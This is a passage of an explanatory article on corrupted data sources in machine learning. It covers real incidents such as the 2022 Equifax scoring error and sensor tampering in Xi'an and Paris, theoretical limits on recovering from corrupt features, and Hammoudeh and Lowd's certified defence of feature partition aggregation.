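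However, an attacker may also control the labels. A lender records its own outcomes, but a weather model may have to predict tomorrow's temperature at the same thermometer that supplied today's. Someone who controls that thermometer controls both a feature and the label. Under Hammoudeh and Lowd's extended definition, a false label counts as much as a corrupted column, so 100 days of tampering would be an attack of size 100 or more.

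When a company buys embeddings, many of its columns come from one vendor. Suppose a vendor reads news and company filings and sells 300 numbers that summarise each company. A bank adds these 300 columns to its own data and trains a model on the result. It must also buy the numbers for every new business that applies for a loan, so the vendor takes part in both training and prediction. A guarantee against three corrupted columns would be useless here, because a single break-in at the vendor could corrupt all 300.

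The vendor would also replace all its numbers for an innocent reason when it retrains its own model, which gives every company a new embedding that isn't comparable with the old one. Little changes if the bank retrains its model on the new embeddings, but if it keeps its old model, the result is like the switch from months to weeks in the phone company's figures, only much worse. An intruder could make malicious changes at the same time, when the bank expects all the numbers to change.

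If the bank bought embeddings from a second vendor, it couldn't compare the two sets number by number, because the 40th number in one embedding has nothing to do with the 40th in another. It could compare which companies each vendor treats as similar, which would catch gross tampering but probably not a change to one applicant. It helps the bank that a vendor selling the same numbers to hundreds of customers usually won't know what any one customer is predicting. An intruder at the vendor would reach many models at once but wouldn't have the labels for any of them.

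### Arrangements that split the data by rows

Some arrangements with many contributors do not have this weakness. If 20 hospitals of equal size pool complete records of different patients, each controls 5% of the rows. A corrupt hospital can falsify everything in its own rows, including the diagnoses, but can't alter the other 95%. If each hospital uses the model on its own patients, the corrupt one supplies no inputs for the other hospitals' predictions.

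That hospital can still do damage, since 5% is more than most guarantees against row poisoning cover. But the row-based approach is at least suited to this case. The hospitals could train one model each and let the 20 models vote, as in Levine and Feizi's scheme. If the vote would be 14 to 6 with every hospital honest, one corrupt hospital could at worst make it 13 to 7, without changing the prediction.

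However, the hospitals need to know where their columns come from. If all 20 send blood samples to one laboratory, the laboratory fills the same columns for every patient, and all 20 models would learn from its results. The pooled data would then be split by rows between hospitals and by columns between the laboratory and everyone else.

Text from many websites is also divided by rows, because each site contributes whole documents. An editor who plants false text on Wikipedia changes only Wikipedia's documents. The split-view attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* lets the new owner of a web page replace its earlier content, and column suppliers can also change past data. Websites usually supply nothing at prediction time. If the model searches the web while it answers, a site affects only the answers that draw on it.

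### The Equifax error of 2022

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculated attributes and ran scoring models on them. The server then began to calculate some date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB gives the example of whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), citing an anonymous source in the credit resale industry, named two others, the number of inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account.

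Such an error in a few columns could lower some people's scores and raise others'. Suppose the fixed date was 17 March 2021. Someone who opened a first account in March 2012 and applied for a mortgage at the end of March 2022 had 120 months of credit history. The server would have reported 108, and a shorter history tends to lower a score. Another applicant had asked three lenders for credit in the past week. The server would have counted inquiries in the month before 17 March 2021 and might have found none, which would tend to raise the score.

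The scoring models, including FICO's, applied their usual formulas to wrong inputs. These statistical models had been fitted to data on past borrowers, and the false figures reached them only at test time, so there was no poisoning. One source mistakenly corrupted a few features for many people, and this affected deployed models.

According to the CFPB, Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. In August 2022, Equifax said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more. The 139,000 and 300,000 figures are compatible if the larger one also includes scores that rose. National Mortgage Professional reported that about 12% of mortgage scores from the server had changed, most of them by 10 points or less.

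The practical effect is harder to establish. Equifax expected that only a small number of people had received a different credit decision. The CFPB found that thousands may have received worse terms. Neither estimate shows how much harm a deliberate attack could do, because nobody chose the false values to move scores. An attacker could choose the columns and people where a change matters most.

The error also left the stored credit reports untouched. It arose in the calculation between those reports and the scoring model, so neither a borrower checking their report nor an audit of the records alone would have found it. For a lender that buys attributes, the data source includes the supplier's code as well as its records.

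Equifax made another coding error in the same month that did change stored data, duplicating disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 consumer files. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but was still removing duplicates in November. It also found that Equifax discovered 10,000 more during the cleanup, some possibly dating back to January 2020. Any model trained on those files in the meantime could have learned from the duplicates.

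The date error ended on 6 April according to Equifax and on 8 April according to the regulator. The penalties came much later. Pennsylvania settled for $485,000 in March 2024. New York obtained $725,000, and National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* puts the number of New Yorkers whose scores were lowered at about 76,000, or over 77,000 by the state's count. CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) records a $15 million penalty in January 2025, which also covered the company's handling of disputes. It attributes the faulty scores to "test code" that Equifax had put into a live system.

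### Cotton in Xi'an, a thermometer in Paris

In February and March 2016, the heads of two district environmental bureaus in the Chinese city of Xi'an ordered staff to falsify data from national monitoring stations, according to Daily Pakistan. The staff stuffed cotton into the air samplers. The cotton filtered out smog particles much as a face mask would, according to Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). One official told the court that he was under "immense pressure" because his performance reviews depended on the readings.

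Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that seven people went to prison for terms of 15 to 22 months. Their offence was damaging a computer system, and the method was blocking air samplers with cotton. According to a summary of the court's reasoning on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the samplers were an integral part of an automated system that sent readings to a national centre and published them in real time. Blocking the airflow distorted the figures for PM10 and PM2.5, fine particles that are two of the main measures of air pollution.

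These officials had less power than the attacker in Hammoudeh and Lowd's model. Cotton can only lower a reading, and by an amount that depends on the air that day. It can't produce a chosen number such as 777 or change readings the centre has already received. But the officials didn't need precision, since any reduction served their purpose.

The false readings directly distorted the published figures and the reviews that relied on them. It is unclear whether anyone trained a forecasting model on the readings. Such a model would have learned from two winter months of data that made the air at those stations seem cleaner than it was.

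A more recent case involves a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings decide bets on the temperature in Paris. DL News reports that the sensor recorded a sharp rise and a quick fall in temperature on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. Several new accounts on Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, won large sums on those days. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) found that the total staked on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount for a Paris temperature bet that month.

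Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering with an automated data system. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy et al., CNN) also reports the complaint. As of 23 April 2026, no court had tested this suspicion. NPR (2026) repeats theories from internet forums that the tampering was done with a cigarette lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

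The sensor's reading decided the bets, so a cheat did not need to fool a learned model. Other instruments helped expose the anomaly, and NPR published a chart comparing the spike with readings from another sensor in Paris. An unusual applicant in a lender's table would not stand out like that, because lenders do not expect one applicant's values to nearly match another's.

### Why missing reports are weak evidence

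None of these incidents is a confirmed, deliberate attack on a deployed learned model. The Equifax error reached such models by accident. In Xi'an, people deliberately falsified a source, but their known target was published readings. The threat still seems realistic because both parts of it have happened separately. Faults at one supplier can change the output of models at many companies, and people with access to a source will falsify it if they have enough to gain.

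A successful attack might never become public. Equifax had fixed its error by 8 April 2022, but lenders first heard of it around 20 May, judging by the report in National Mortgage Professional. The mortgage company Fannie Mae issued a notice on 1 June, according to CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, and wide press coverage followed in August. In *Warren, Warner, Krishnamoorthi Blast Equifax, Demand Answers for “Deeply Troubling” Allegations* (2022), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lawmakers criticised the company for these delays. If lenders took six weeks to hear of a mistake that affected hundreds of thousands of people, a theft that affected 20 loans could easily go undisclosed.

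The lender would have trouble finding those 20 loans by itself. If it approves 10,000 loans a year and 5% normally default, it can expect about 500 defaults. That total typically varies by about 22 in either direction by chance, since $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 22$. An intruder who gets 20 more bad loans approved, worth 300,000 euros at 15,000 euros each, would raise the total to about 520, which is within the normal variation. Many of the defaults would come months after the attack, when the false figures may already be gone.

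An altered row in a supplier's database may leave neither physical evidence, like the cotton in Xi'an, nor a public record, like the Paris bets. Under VFL there is even less to investigate, because the active party has at best a record of embeddings.

Attacks of this kind could also be rare. A dishonest borrower can lie on the application form, which is much easier than breaking into a phone company. Someone who breaks into a credit bureau can sell the personal data at once, without learning how any lender's model works. Liu and colleagues report growing commercial use of VFL, but there may still be too few systems handling valuable decisions to attract many attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is equally consistent with attacks being rare and with attacks going unnoticed.

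## What theory says can and cannot be recovered when a source is corrupt

We can work out how much a lender could recover from an attack even without a confirmed one to study. Some limits apply to every possible defence because they depend only on what information reaches the lender.

### Two truths behind the same data

Suppose five sources each report a borrower's monthly pay, and at most two of them give false figures. Three report 2,000 and two report 3,000. The true pay must be 2,000, because if it were 3,000, three sources would have given false figures. Choosing different false figures wouldn't hide the true one, since it always has at least three reports and any false figure has at most two.

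Now suppose there are four sources, again with up to two corrupt. A and B report 2,000, while C and D report 3,000. Either the true pay is 2,000 and C and D are corrupt, or it is 3,000 and A and B are corrupt. The reports are the same in both cases, so no method that works from the reports alone can be reliable in both. Picking a figure at random doesn't help, since the chances of picking 2,000 and of picking 3,000 add up to at most 1, so in one of the two cases the method will be right no more than half the time.

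If up to $q$ of $p$ equally informative sources may be corrupt, at least $p - q$ sources report the true figure and at most $q$ report any false one. The lender can therefore recover the truth if $p > 2q$. Otherwise, two different truths can produce the same data. Data on more borrowers doesn't help, because the corrupt sources can add 1,000 in every row, which leaves every row equally ambiguous. Outside information does help, such as a payslip or knowing that a particular supplier is honest.

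The limit on how many sources can be corrupt must also come from outside the data. If three of the five sources had reported the same false figure of 2,000, the lender would have received the same reports as in the first example and accepted that figure.

Detecting a false figure is easier than correcting it. As long as one source is honest, its report will contradict any false figure. The lender with four sources therefore knows that a figure is false and can refer the application to a person, but it can't tell which pair to believe.

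Honest reports may also differ slightly, for instance because one source counts overtime and another doesn't. The lender could then take the median. With five reports and at most two liars, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest reports.

### Sensors attacked at fixed positions

Most sources don't report copies of the same figure. Control theory has a version of the bound for sensors that measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a system whose state $s_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers that change by a known rule, with $p$ sensors that report known combinations of them:

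$$s_{t+1} = A s_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t + e_t.$$

The attack $e_t$ is zero for an honest sensor and can be any number for a corrupt one. The attacker controls at most $q$ sensors, always the same ones, and the operator doesn't know which. Fawzi and colleagues argue that a fixed set is realistic because capturing a sensor takes time and an attacker has no reason to give one up. The same reasoning applies to an intruder at the phone company.

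Take two different starting states and call their difference $z$. The operator can recover the starting state from $T$ rounds of readings exactly when, for every nonzero $z$, more than $2q$ sensors would register the difference at some point:

$$\big|\operatorname{supp}(Cz) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\big| > 2q.$$

Here $\operatorname{supp}$ is the set of sensors with nonzero entries. In other words, the state must stay observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings still determine it. The proof follows the four-source example. If at most $2q$ sensors can distinguish two states, we can split those sensors into two groups of at most $q$. When the first state is true, the attacker can make the first group report the second state. When the second state is true, the attacker can make the second group report the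 first state. The readings are the same in both cases.

Consider a car moving along a straight road at constant speed, with three sensors for position and two for speed. If two possible positions are 50 metres apart and the speed is the same, only the three position sensors give different readings. Since 3 exceeds $2q$ only up to $q = 1$, the operator can withstand only one corrupt sensor, although there are five. An attacker who controlled two position sensors could add 50 metres to all their readings, and the third would then appear to be the corrupt one. The speed is better protected because a difference in speed soon changes the position too, and so affects the readings of all five sensors.

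Fawzi and colleagues show that watching for more than $n$ rounds, which is two for the car, can't increase the number of correctable sensors. That number is always below $p/2$, and for almost all choices of $A$ and $C$ it reaches the maximum of $\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$, which is two sensors out of five or one out of four. The car is an exception because its speed sensors don't respond to position at all. Such exact zeros are common in real equipment, so an engineer would have to check the particular system. In the worst case, the direct check requires a test for each of the $2^p$ sets of sensors, which is 32 tests for five sensors but over a quadrillion for 50.

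The state may be hard to find even when the readings determine it. The best method looks for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain the readings, but this problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is known for it in general. A faster method picks the state that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of their number. Suppose three sensors measure $10s$, $s$ and $s$, the true $s$ is 0, and the first sensor falsely reports 10. Choosing $s = 0$ leaves one discrepancy of 10, while $s = 1$ leaves two discrepancies of 1. The faster method wrongly picks $s = 1$ because its total is smaller, although $s = 0$ has fewer discrepancies. This method can therefore fail when one source has much more influence than the others.

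The operator in this model knows exactly how the sensors relate to the state, and uncorrupted sensors give exact readings. A lender doesn't know exactly how phone bills relate to pay or default, and must learn this from columns that may be false. But it needs only a correct prediction, not the true value of every column. If borrower 1 would get the loan under either explanation of the data, the lender doesn't need to know which is true.

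### Information that only one source holds

If only one sensor can distinguish two states, the operator can't tolerate any corruption of that sensor. Detecting the corruption doesn't help, because the other sensors can't supply what it should have reported.

The lender has the same problem. In the earlier example, an honest phone column raised accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the phone company sends coin flips for new applicants, no method can predict more than 80% correctly, because the lender's other data doesn't contain the missing information. A good defence can keep accuracy from falling below 80%.

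Checks between columns have a related limit. Suppose the employer-data firm shuffles "months in job" among the applicants. The average and spread stay the same, so the column looks normal by itself. If job length usually rises with the number of open accounts, the lender might notice that the connection has disappeared and could use the accounts to estimate part of the missing information. But if job length is unrelated to every other column, the lender can neither detect the shuffle from the applicants' records nor undo it.

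### Attributes flipped at unknown rates

Learning theorists have studied false features since the 1980s, usually as random errors rather than attacks. Goldman and Sloan (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, consider yes-or-no features that are sometimes flipped at random, while the labels stay correct. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong for at most a small share $\epsilon$ of records.

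If every feature has the same error rate, Goldman and Sloan's algorithm can learn simple "and" rules, such as "missed payments and late bills", at any rate below one half, without knowing the rate. But if each feature has its own unknown rate, no algorithm can tolerate more than very little error. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as $2\epsilon$ per feature and notes that no amount of data can overcome it. The proof again uses two truths that produce the same data.

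A small example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the bureau records whether a borrower has missed payments, and the phone company records whether there are late bills. Half of all borrowers have missed payments, half have late bills, and the two true answers differ at random for 12% of borrowers. There are two possible worlds:

| | Who defaults | Errors in bureau's records | Errors in phone company's records |
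|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Everyone with missed payments | 12% | None |
| World 2 | Everyone with late bills | None | 12% |

In both worlds, the lender receives two columns that each disagree with the label in 12% of rows, independently of each other, and it can't tell which world it is in. For the 12% of borrowers whose true answers differ between the two worlds, any prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other. The error rates of any prediction rule in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them is 6% or more, and the lender can't guarantee an error rate of at most 5%.

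Only one of the two sources is corrupt in each world, so this is the half-of-sources bound again, with $p = 2$ and $q = 1$. The limit also applies to a deliberate attacker, who can imitate random errors. Goldman and Sloan's positive result doesn't carry over, because a compromised source corrupts only its own columns and doesn't have to do so at random. *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (Sloan, 1992) withdrew an earlier claim of an efficient algorithm for malicious errors in the features, and left open whether one exists.

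Goldman and Sloan's limit assumes that the learner will be tested on accurate records. Cheraghchi and colleagues point out that prediction is much easier when the columns still contain the same errors. The limit is therefore most relevant when an intruder corrupts the training data but is gone before the lender uses the model.

Knowing the error rates can remove the ambiguity. An audit that found no errors in the bureau's records would rule out World 1. *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) credits Decatur and Gennaro with efficient algorithms for learning simple rules when the rates are known. It also proves that some more complicated rules, those based on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, are unlearnable under most kinds of noise, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise arises.

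Cheraghchi and colleagues instead let the learner return a short list of rules, at least one of which must be accurate. In the example, the list would be "follow the bureau" and "follow the phone company". The lender could then investigate to choose between them. They give an efficient method for "and" rules with few features, provided the true features are independent enough. For rules that follow the majority of a large set of features, the list can become exponentially long.

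### Bounded changes to every column

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, treat false columns as a problem of choosing weights in a linear model. Let $w$ be the weights and let $\delta_i$ be the disturbance of column $i$, a list with one change for each row. Each disturbance can have length at most $c_i$, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Xu and colleagues choose the weights that give the smallest error under the worst disturbance, and prove that

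$$\min_w \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le c_i} \|y - (X + \Delta)w\|_2 \;=\; \min_w \Big\{ \|y - Xw\|_2 + \sum_i c_i |w_i| \Big\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_i$. Guarding against the worst disturbance is thus the same as fitting the table as received and adding a penalty for each weight, in proportion to how far its column might be wrong.

The proof is short. Without a disturbance, the errors are $e = y - Xw$. With one, they become $e - \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. A sum of vectors can't be longer than their combined lengths, so the total error is at most $\|e\|_2 + \sum_i c_i |w_i|$. The attacker can reach this maximum by making every disturbance add to the existing errors, with

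$$\delta_i = -c_i \operatorname{sign}(w_i)\, \frac{e}{\|e\|_2}.$$

All the terms then point in the same direction and their lengths add up. If $e$ is zero, any common direction works.

When the limits are equal and the columns are scaled to the same length, this is the Lasso, a widely used regression method that sets some weights to exactly zero. The usual Lasso squares the error term, but this only changes the size of the penalty needed. Other assumptions about the disturbance lead to other penalties. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) obtains the elastic net, a relative of the Lasso, by combining disturbances of individual columns with a disturbance of the whole table.

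If the true columns differ from the ones the lender received by no more than these limits, the guarantee covers the fit to the true table. But the limits apply to whole columns, so changing every value in a column of 50,000 rows by 0.1 counts the same as changing one value by 22.4. Both give a disturbance of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 22.4$.

A compromised source can exceed any such limit. Raising $c_i$ increases the penalty on column $i$ until the best weight is zero, which amounts to dropping the column. That is sensible if the lender knows which supplier is corrupt. Otherwise, it must raise the limits for all the columns, which eventually makes every weight zero.

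Xu and colleagues mention that their approach can also cover changes to an unknown subset of at most $k$ features. If any one column can change by at most $c$, the same proof gives a penalty of $c$ times the largest weight. This penalty encourages the model to spread weight across columns. For example, if two suppliers send the same figure, weights of 1 and 0 make the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5. The Lasso penalty is $c$ in both cases, but the one-column penalty falls from $c$ to $0.5c$ with equal weights. If the change can be unlimited, however, even a tiny weight is unsafe, because a large enough value in one column can outweigh all the others. The model then needs a way to cap each source's influence, such as taking a median or a vote.

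### Features deleted at prediction time

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, prepare a classifier to lose features after training. They assume that up to $K$ features of each test record may become zero, as when pixels in a camera fail. The training data is clean. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, let $m_j = y w_j x_j$ be the amount feature $j$ adds to the score in favour of the right answer. The worst deletion removes the $K$ largest of these amounts, so the method minimises the sum over all training records of

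$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_j m_j + \text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest } m_j\Big),$$

plus a penalty on large weights. If one set of weights gives a borrower contributions of 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the total is 2.6, but deleting the largest leaves only 0.6. Other weights might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.3, for a total of 2.1, or 1.2 after the worst deletion. The method would prefer the second set for this borrower even though its original total is lower.

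Globerson and Roweis compared the method with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. In an artificial test with 20 features, they deleted the most informative feature with increasing probability. The standard classifier's error rate rose, while the new method's stayed roughly constant. The new method also lost less accuracy on pairs of handwritten digits when up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted at random. On one of two spam collections, it was better only up to about 20 deleted words. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

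These results probably overstate the method's advantage somewhat. Globerson and Roweis chose $K$ using a separate set of labelled examples with the same number of deletions as the test set. A lender preparing for an unknown attack would have no such examples. They also trained on only 50 examples per digit and 50 emails, and classifiers trained in the usual way tend to rely too much on a few features when data is scarce.

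In the main version, the deleted features can differ from one record to the next. Globerson and Roweis also consider deleting the same features from every record, which is closer to losing a whole source. This version is less pessimistic but harder to compute, because the simplest method tries every possible set of $K$ features. Choosing 10 out of 50 gives about 10 billion sets. A lender that knows which columns come from which supplier could avoid this problem by removing only its four suppliers in turn.

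However, a false value can do more damage than a deleted one. In the example above, deleting the first contribution of 0.9 leaves a total of 1.2. If the source could instead change that contribution to −5, the total would be −3.8 and the prediction would be wrong. If the lender rejects any value outside the range from −1 to 1 and the feature's weight is 0.9, a false value can lower the contribution to −0.9 at worst. The total is then 0.3, and the prediction is still correct.

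### Redundancy and a limit on corruption

A defence therefore needs several sources that carry the information behind a decision, and a limit on how many of them are corrupt. If one unknown source may be corrupt, the lender needs three equally informative sources to correct it. Two are enough if the lender can identify the corrupt one. If only one source carries the information, the lender can do no better than predict the outcome from the other columns.

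The sources also have to be independent. Two credit bureaus that buy bankruptcy records from the same vendor count as one source of bankruptcy data, even if their other records differ. Comparing the columns can't prove that only one source is corrupt, because several corrupt sources can agree. The lender has to base the assumption of a single corrupt source on what it knows about the suppliers, including which ones share vendors or systems. Voting certificates, which come from training separate models on separate features, also depend on redundancy and a limit on corruption.

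## Guarantees from training separate models on separate features

If a lender trains a single model on all its columns, one false column can influence every prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, instead trains many small models, each on a separate subset of the columns, and combines their predictions by vote. A false column can change at most one vote because only one model uses it. If the winning margin is wide enough, the prediction stays the same whatever values the attacker chooses.

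### From votes to a guarantee

The lender divides its $d$ columns into $T$ sets that don't overlap and trains one submodel on each set, using all the rows and all the labels. For a new applicant, each submodel sees only its own columns and votes for a label. The ensemble predicts the label with the most votes. Ties go to the label with the lower number, so with 0 for repayment and 1 for default, a tie counts as repayment.

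Let $c_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label $a$, and $c_b$ the number for the runner-up $b$. The gap between them is

$$g = c_a - c_b - [b < a],$$

where the last term is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the prediction can't change as long as the number of false columns is at most

$$r = \lfloor g/2 \rfloor.$$

The proof starts from the fact that a false column changes at most one vote, even if the attacker falsifies it in every training row and in the applicant's record. The most harmful change moves a vote from $a$ to $b$, which reduces the difference between their vote counts by two. After $q$ such changes the difference is $c_a - c_b - 2q$. Label $a$ still wins if this is at least 0 when ties favour $a$, or at least 1 when they favour $b$. In both cases the condition is $2q \le g$. Making a third label win takes at least as many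 changes, because that label starts no closer to $a$ than the runner-up does.

Suppose 21 submodels vote 15 to 6 that an applicant will repay. The gap is 9, and half of it, rounded down, is 4. Four false columns can narrow the vote to 11 to 10, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but a fifth can reverse it. An odd number of votes for two labels can't tie, so the tie rule matters only when the number of submodels is even. With 20 submodels, for example, four changes can turn a 14-to-6 vote into a tie. If ties go to repayment, the guarantee is 4 when the original prediction is repayment and 3 when it is default.

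The theorem compares votes on true data with votes on false data. The lender has only the data it received, but the argument also works in reverse. If at most four columns are false, restoring the true values would change at most four votes, so an ensemble that votes 15 to 6 on the received data would have made the same prediction from the true data. That prediction might still be wrong. Certified feature robustness, as defined earlier, also requires a correct prediction, which the lender can check only for borrowers whose outcomes it knows.

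The guarantee also depends on keeping the columns apart throughout the process. If the lender estimated missing pay figures from late phone bills, a false phone bill would also reach the submodel for pay, and one column could change two votes. The problem would be worse if the lender trained only on borrowers in the phone company's records, because the phone company could then remove rows from every submodel's training data by leaving customers out. Choosing the sets of columns by looking at the data is risky for the same reason. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest tuning the division on validation data, but their theorem assumes the division is fixed.

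Training must also be repeatable, or a submodel with only true columns might change its vote by chance. Deep partition aggregation, the row-based method by Levine and Feizi that Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted, makes training repeatable by sorting the training rows and fixing the random seeds. It assigns each row to a group based only on that row's contents, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding a row doesn't change the other rows' groups. Its guarantee uses the same formula as above but counts inserted and removed rows instead of columns.

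Feature partition aggregation has the opposite weakness. Every submodel trains on part of every row, so one entirely made-up borrower could in principle change all the votes.

### A second round of voting

When there are more than two labels, some submodels vote for neither of the top two, and the plurality rule doesn't count which of those two they score higher. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also apply a run-off rule to the same submodels, which Rezaei and colleagues designed for row-based ensembles. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second, each submodel votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

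Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the rule with four submodels and three labels. Two submodels vote for label 0, one for label 1 and one for label 2. The gap under plurality voting is 1, so the guarantee is 0. Moving one vote from label 0 to label 1 would make label 1 win.

The run-off raises the guarantee to 1 because the submodels that voted for labels 1 and 2 both rank label 0 second. Label 0 would beat either label by 3 to 1 in the second round. If the attacker moves a vote from label 0 to label 1, label 1 leads the first round with two votes, and label 0 advances on the tie rule because it and label 2 have one vote each. The second round ends 2 to 2, and label 0 wins on the tie rule again.

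The winner of a run-off can lose in two ways. A rival can reach the second round and beat it there, which requires the attacker to make enough changes for the harder of those two steps. Alternatively, two rivals can overtake the winner in the first round and eliminate it. The guarantee is the smaller of the numbers of changes that the winner can withstand in these two cases.

Counting changes for the second route takes a recursion. Let $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ be the winner's first-round gaps over two rivals. Moving one of its votes to a rival reduces the gap to that rival by two and the gap to the other by one, so the number of changes it can withstand is

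$$D(\Delta, \Delta') = 1 + \min\{D(\Delta-2, \Delta'-1),\; D(\Delta-1, \Delta'-2)\}.$$

The paper gives two versions of the stopping rule. In the main text, $D$ is 0 when the larger gap is at most 1, unless both gaps equal 1. Lemma 7 in the supplement uses the smaller gap instead, but its proof uses the larger one, and an example supports the larger-gap version. Suppose the winner is five votes ahead of one rival and tied with a second, which loses ties to the winner. The attacker must put the winner behind both rivals. Moving two votes from the winner to the first rival only cuts that lead from 5 to 1, so two changes are not enough. The smaller-gap version would give $D = 0$, which is safe but unnecessarily low.

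None of this affects a lender that predicts only repayment or default, because with two labels the run-off and the plurality vote give the same result.

### Other ways to limit a false feature

The main baseline in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments is randomized ablation, which hides most of a record's features and protects only test records. On their weather data, it worked best with 45 of the 128 features visible at a time. A single false feature is then visible in 35% of the repetitions, and at least one of two false features is visible in 58%. If the attacker could change the result whenever a false feature was visible, two false features could overturn any majority. With 21 submodels trained on separate columns, a false feature can affect only one of the 21 votes, or less than 5%.

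Randomized ablation also needs a model that can work with most of its inputs missing, which generally rules out decision trees. Feature partition aggregation can use any type of submodel, as long as training it on the same data always produces the same model.

Calzavara and colleagues also divide features, in their case among ensembles of decision trees. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, this method handles only yes-or-no predictions and changes to test records. Calculating its guarantee is NP-complete in the worst case, and a user may need a different model for each number of false features.

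### Results on images, weather and houses

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. The image datasets each have ten labels, and a feature is one pixel, including all three of its colour values in CIFAR-10. The task in Weather is to predict temperature from the date, time, location and other measurements. In Ames, it is to predict house prices from details such as floor area.

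For the two tables, each submodel predicts a number and the ensemble takes the median. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature or 15% of the true price. The voting argument still works, because the median of 21 numbers is above a limit only if at least 11 of them are. Suppose the true temperature is 15°C, six submodels predict more than 18°C, and two predict less than 12°C. The vote on the upper limit is 15 to 6, so four votes can change safely. The vote on the lower limit is 19 to 2, which allows eight changes, so the guarantee is the smaller number, four.

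This table gives each method's best median guarantee and the accuracy at that setting. The ablation results are for an improved version by Jia and colleagues.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Submodels | Median guarantee | Accuracy | Ablation: median guarantee | Ablation: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 50,000 | 115 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 60,000 | 60 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
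| Weather | 128 | 3,012,917 | 21 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| Ames | 352 | 2,637 | 21 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

A median of 4 means that at least half of the test predictions were correct and would have stayed correct if any four features were false. On Weather, 76.1% of predictions were correct, so up to about a quarter of all predictions were correct but had a weaker guarantee. The image results use the run-off rule. With plurality voting, the medians were 11 for CIFAR-10 and 9 for MNIST, the latter below randomized ablation's 10.

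Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the protection of training data as coming essentially for free. That is fair when the comparison is with randomized ablation, since the accuracies are similar on three of the four datasets. The 1.7-point difference on Ames is only five of the 293 test houses. But larger guarantees lower accuracy. With settings that gave a median guarantee of 1, feature partition aggregation was right 85.3% of the time on Weather and 84.6% on Ames. Raising the median to 4 on Weather lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, and raising it to 3 on Ames lowered accuracy by 19.

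The two methods also used different kinds of model on the two tables. The submodels were gradient-boosted decision trees, which usually do well on tabular data, while randomized ablation had to use linear models. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method still gave better guarantees and accuracy when restricted to linear submodels, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole advantage.

Feature partition aggregation calculates its guarantees much faster than randomized ablation, because it runs each submodel once instead of evaluating 100,000 altered inputs. It took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, and 0.1 milliseconds instead of 310 for a Weather record. Training was about ten times slower on the two image datasets, with 115 and 60 submodels. It was 18 times faster on Weather, with 31 submodels, and 60 times faster on Ames, with 51, because decision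 trees train quickly.

For images, the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how the pixels are divided among the submodels. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each submodel pixels spaced evenly across the picture. With 25 submodels on CIFAR-10, this certified 53.0% of predictions against eight false pixels, compared with 42.5% for a random division. Even spacing has no clear equivalent in a table, and they divided the columns of Weather and Ames at random. The result then depends partly on chance. With 11 submodels on Weather, the share of predictions certified against four false features averaged 42.5% over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

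Using more submodels allows larger guarantees but gives each submodel less information. With 11 submodels on Weather, an average of 58.9% of predictions had a guarantee of at least 3, but no prediction could have one above 5. With 31 submodels, only 52.7% had a guarantee of at least 3, but 36.8% had one of at least 6.

### Counting sources instead of columns

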